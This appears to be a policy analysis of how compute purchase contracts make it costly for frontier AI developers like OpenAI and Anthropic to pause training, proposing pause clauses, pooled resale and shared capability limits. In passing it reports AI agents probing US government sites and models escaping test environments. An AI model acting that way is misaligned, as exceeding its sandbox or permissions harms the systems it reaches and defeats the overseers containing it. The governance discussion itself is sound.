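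OpenAI abandoned the September run after already using compute on it, and started again with stronger safeguards, which fits the sunk-cost reply. Its contracts did not prevent either pause, but both pauses were short and OpenAI expected them to end, so they are poor evidence about a slowdown lasting a year.

The Chinese report says Anthropic also stopped some work, moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and pausing nonessential training after its own models escaped test environments. In August, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies paused some training even though they were preparing to go public and had very large compute bills. Anthropic's larger compute commitments did not visibly make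 it less willing to pause, although its pause seems to have been narrower than OpenAI's.

Further pauses are likely. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Three days after that announcement, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that became standard practice, a run could be delayed for weeks while the documentation was prepared, and developers would need to plan for idle or reassigned chips.

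### What idle chips would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's payment schedule is an upper bound on what it would waste on unused compute by stopping. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, about $194 million a day, and then an average of $117 billion a year through 2030, about $321 million a day. The table compares these sums with Anthropic's $213 billion in savings, assuming that every chip sits idle.

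| Length of stop | Bill at the 2026–27 rate | Share of savings | Bill at the 2027–30 rate | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | $2.3bn | 1% | $3.8bn | 2% |
| Three months | $17.7bn | 8% | $29bn | 14% |
| One year | $70.7bn | 33% | $117bn | 55% |

A pause like OpenAI's would therefore waste at most about 1% of Anthropic's savings. Anthropic could afford even a three-month stop in the first year. After September 2027, the same stop would cost about two-thirds more and Anthropic may have less in savings, so slowing down is set to become harder.

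The waste would be much lower because Anthropic would keep serving customers. If half of its compute goes to training, as in Amodei's simplified model of an AI company, a 12-day training pause would idle $1.2 billion of compute. In the same model, each dollar spent on serving customers brings in three dollars of revenue, so if Anthropic could find customers for a third of the idle training chips, the revenue would cover the cost of all of them. During the shortage of late 2026, a short training pause might have raised its cash flow.

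The table leaves out the cost of releasing a model late, which could be higher than the cost of idle chips. If investors require a 15% return, delaying a $1 trillion company's profits by 12 days lowers its value by about $4.6 billion, twice the largest possible cost of wasted compute. This assumes customers wait. The loss would be larger if they left for a rival and smaller if rivals paused too. Contracts matter most when a slowdown lasts many months and the developer finds no other use for the chips.

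### Terms that would make slowing down easier

Either side can end Anthropic's SpaceXAI deal by giving notice from early 2027, so Anthropic already has a way to shed about $37 billion a year in commitments. A developer that wanted more room to slow down could ask for three other terms.

A pause clause would let the buyer suspend payments for a set time and add that time to the end of the contract. If Anthropic suspended six months of rent on a five-year lease, the supplier would get that money about five years late. At 8.5% interest, a dollar that arrives five years late is worth about 66 cents today, so a fee of about a third of the suspended rent would compensate the supplier. In a shortage the fee could be far smaller, because the supplier could rent the chips to someone else during the pause.

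The supplier may also have lenders to repay from the rent, so a pause clause would work only if the loan allowed a matching pause or the supplier kept a cash reserve. The clause would need a trigger that the buyer doesn't control, because otherwise a developer with too few customers could claim to be pausing for safety. If an outside evaluator decided when the clause applied, the contract would still show that the buyer was confident about demand, because weak demand would not let the buyer suspend its payments.

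Pooled resale would let a paused developer sell its unused compute hours through a shared market. To keep a pause from speeding up a rival's training, the pool could limit sales to buyers outside the race, such as hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses. This should work well when one developer pauses, but if all of them paused together, they would all be selling at once and the price would drop. Competing developers would also need to design the pool carefully to avoid breaking antitrust law.

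Smaller or shorter minimums would reduce lock-in directly. Under Masten and Crocker's formula, a supplier that could resell chips at 90% of the contract price needs a minimum of only 10%. Suppliers could therefore offer loose terms at little loss during a shortage, but a shortage also gives them the bargaining power to refuse. A buyer with short contracts gives up its place in the queue and may have to pay much higher prices, as Anthropic did for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026.

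Staggered end dates are a cheaper way to get some of the same freedom. If contracts for a fifth of a developer's compute expired each year, it could shrink its compute by that much without paying to end any of them early. That would be too slow for an emergency but useful in a long slowdown, when a pause clause of a few months would not be enough.

### Limits that every developer would follow

None of these terms would protect a developer from rivals that kept going. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman called on AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue, among other things, that cautious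 developers get left behind without shared rules. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

An agreement like this would remove much of the pressure to keep up with rivals, but it would not reduce what developers owe for compute. A developer waiting at a limit could still serve customers with its existing models, so the wait would hurt most if those customers did not use all of its compute. Two developers with the same models could therefore view the same limit very differently if one had bought far more compute than it could sell.

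The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI measures it after pretraining, the first stage of training, on internal code kept out of the training data. By OpenAI's figures, the loss (the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better) fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

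In Anthropic's December 4 reply, cofounder Jared Kaplan pointed out that each company tests on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. He also warned that limiting pretraining alone would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path." OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gain came after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity would not have prevented it.

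Prepaid compute makes Kaplan's warning more serious. A developer that reaches a limit on pretraining must still pay for its chips but has fewer permitted ways to use them. If customers don't need the chips, more reinforcement learning is an obvious use, and it adds almost nothing to the bill. An agreement that covered only one stage of training could therefore shift effort to another stage faster than it would if developers paid by the hour.

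A contract could include a pause clause that suspends rent when a developer reaches an agreed limit, so that it would not pay for chips it could not use while it worked on its safeguards. Someone outside the company would need to confirm that the limit had been reached, because a cloud provider would have little reason to give up rent on the developer's word. OpenAI's proposal names no one for that job, while Kaplan's reply suggests outside evaluators who work inside the AI companies.
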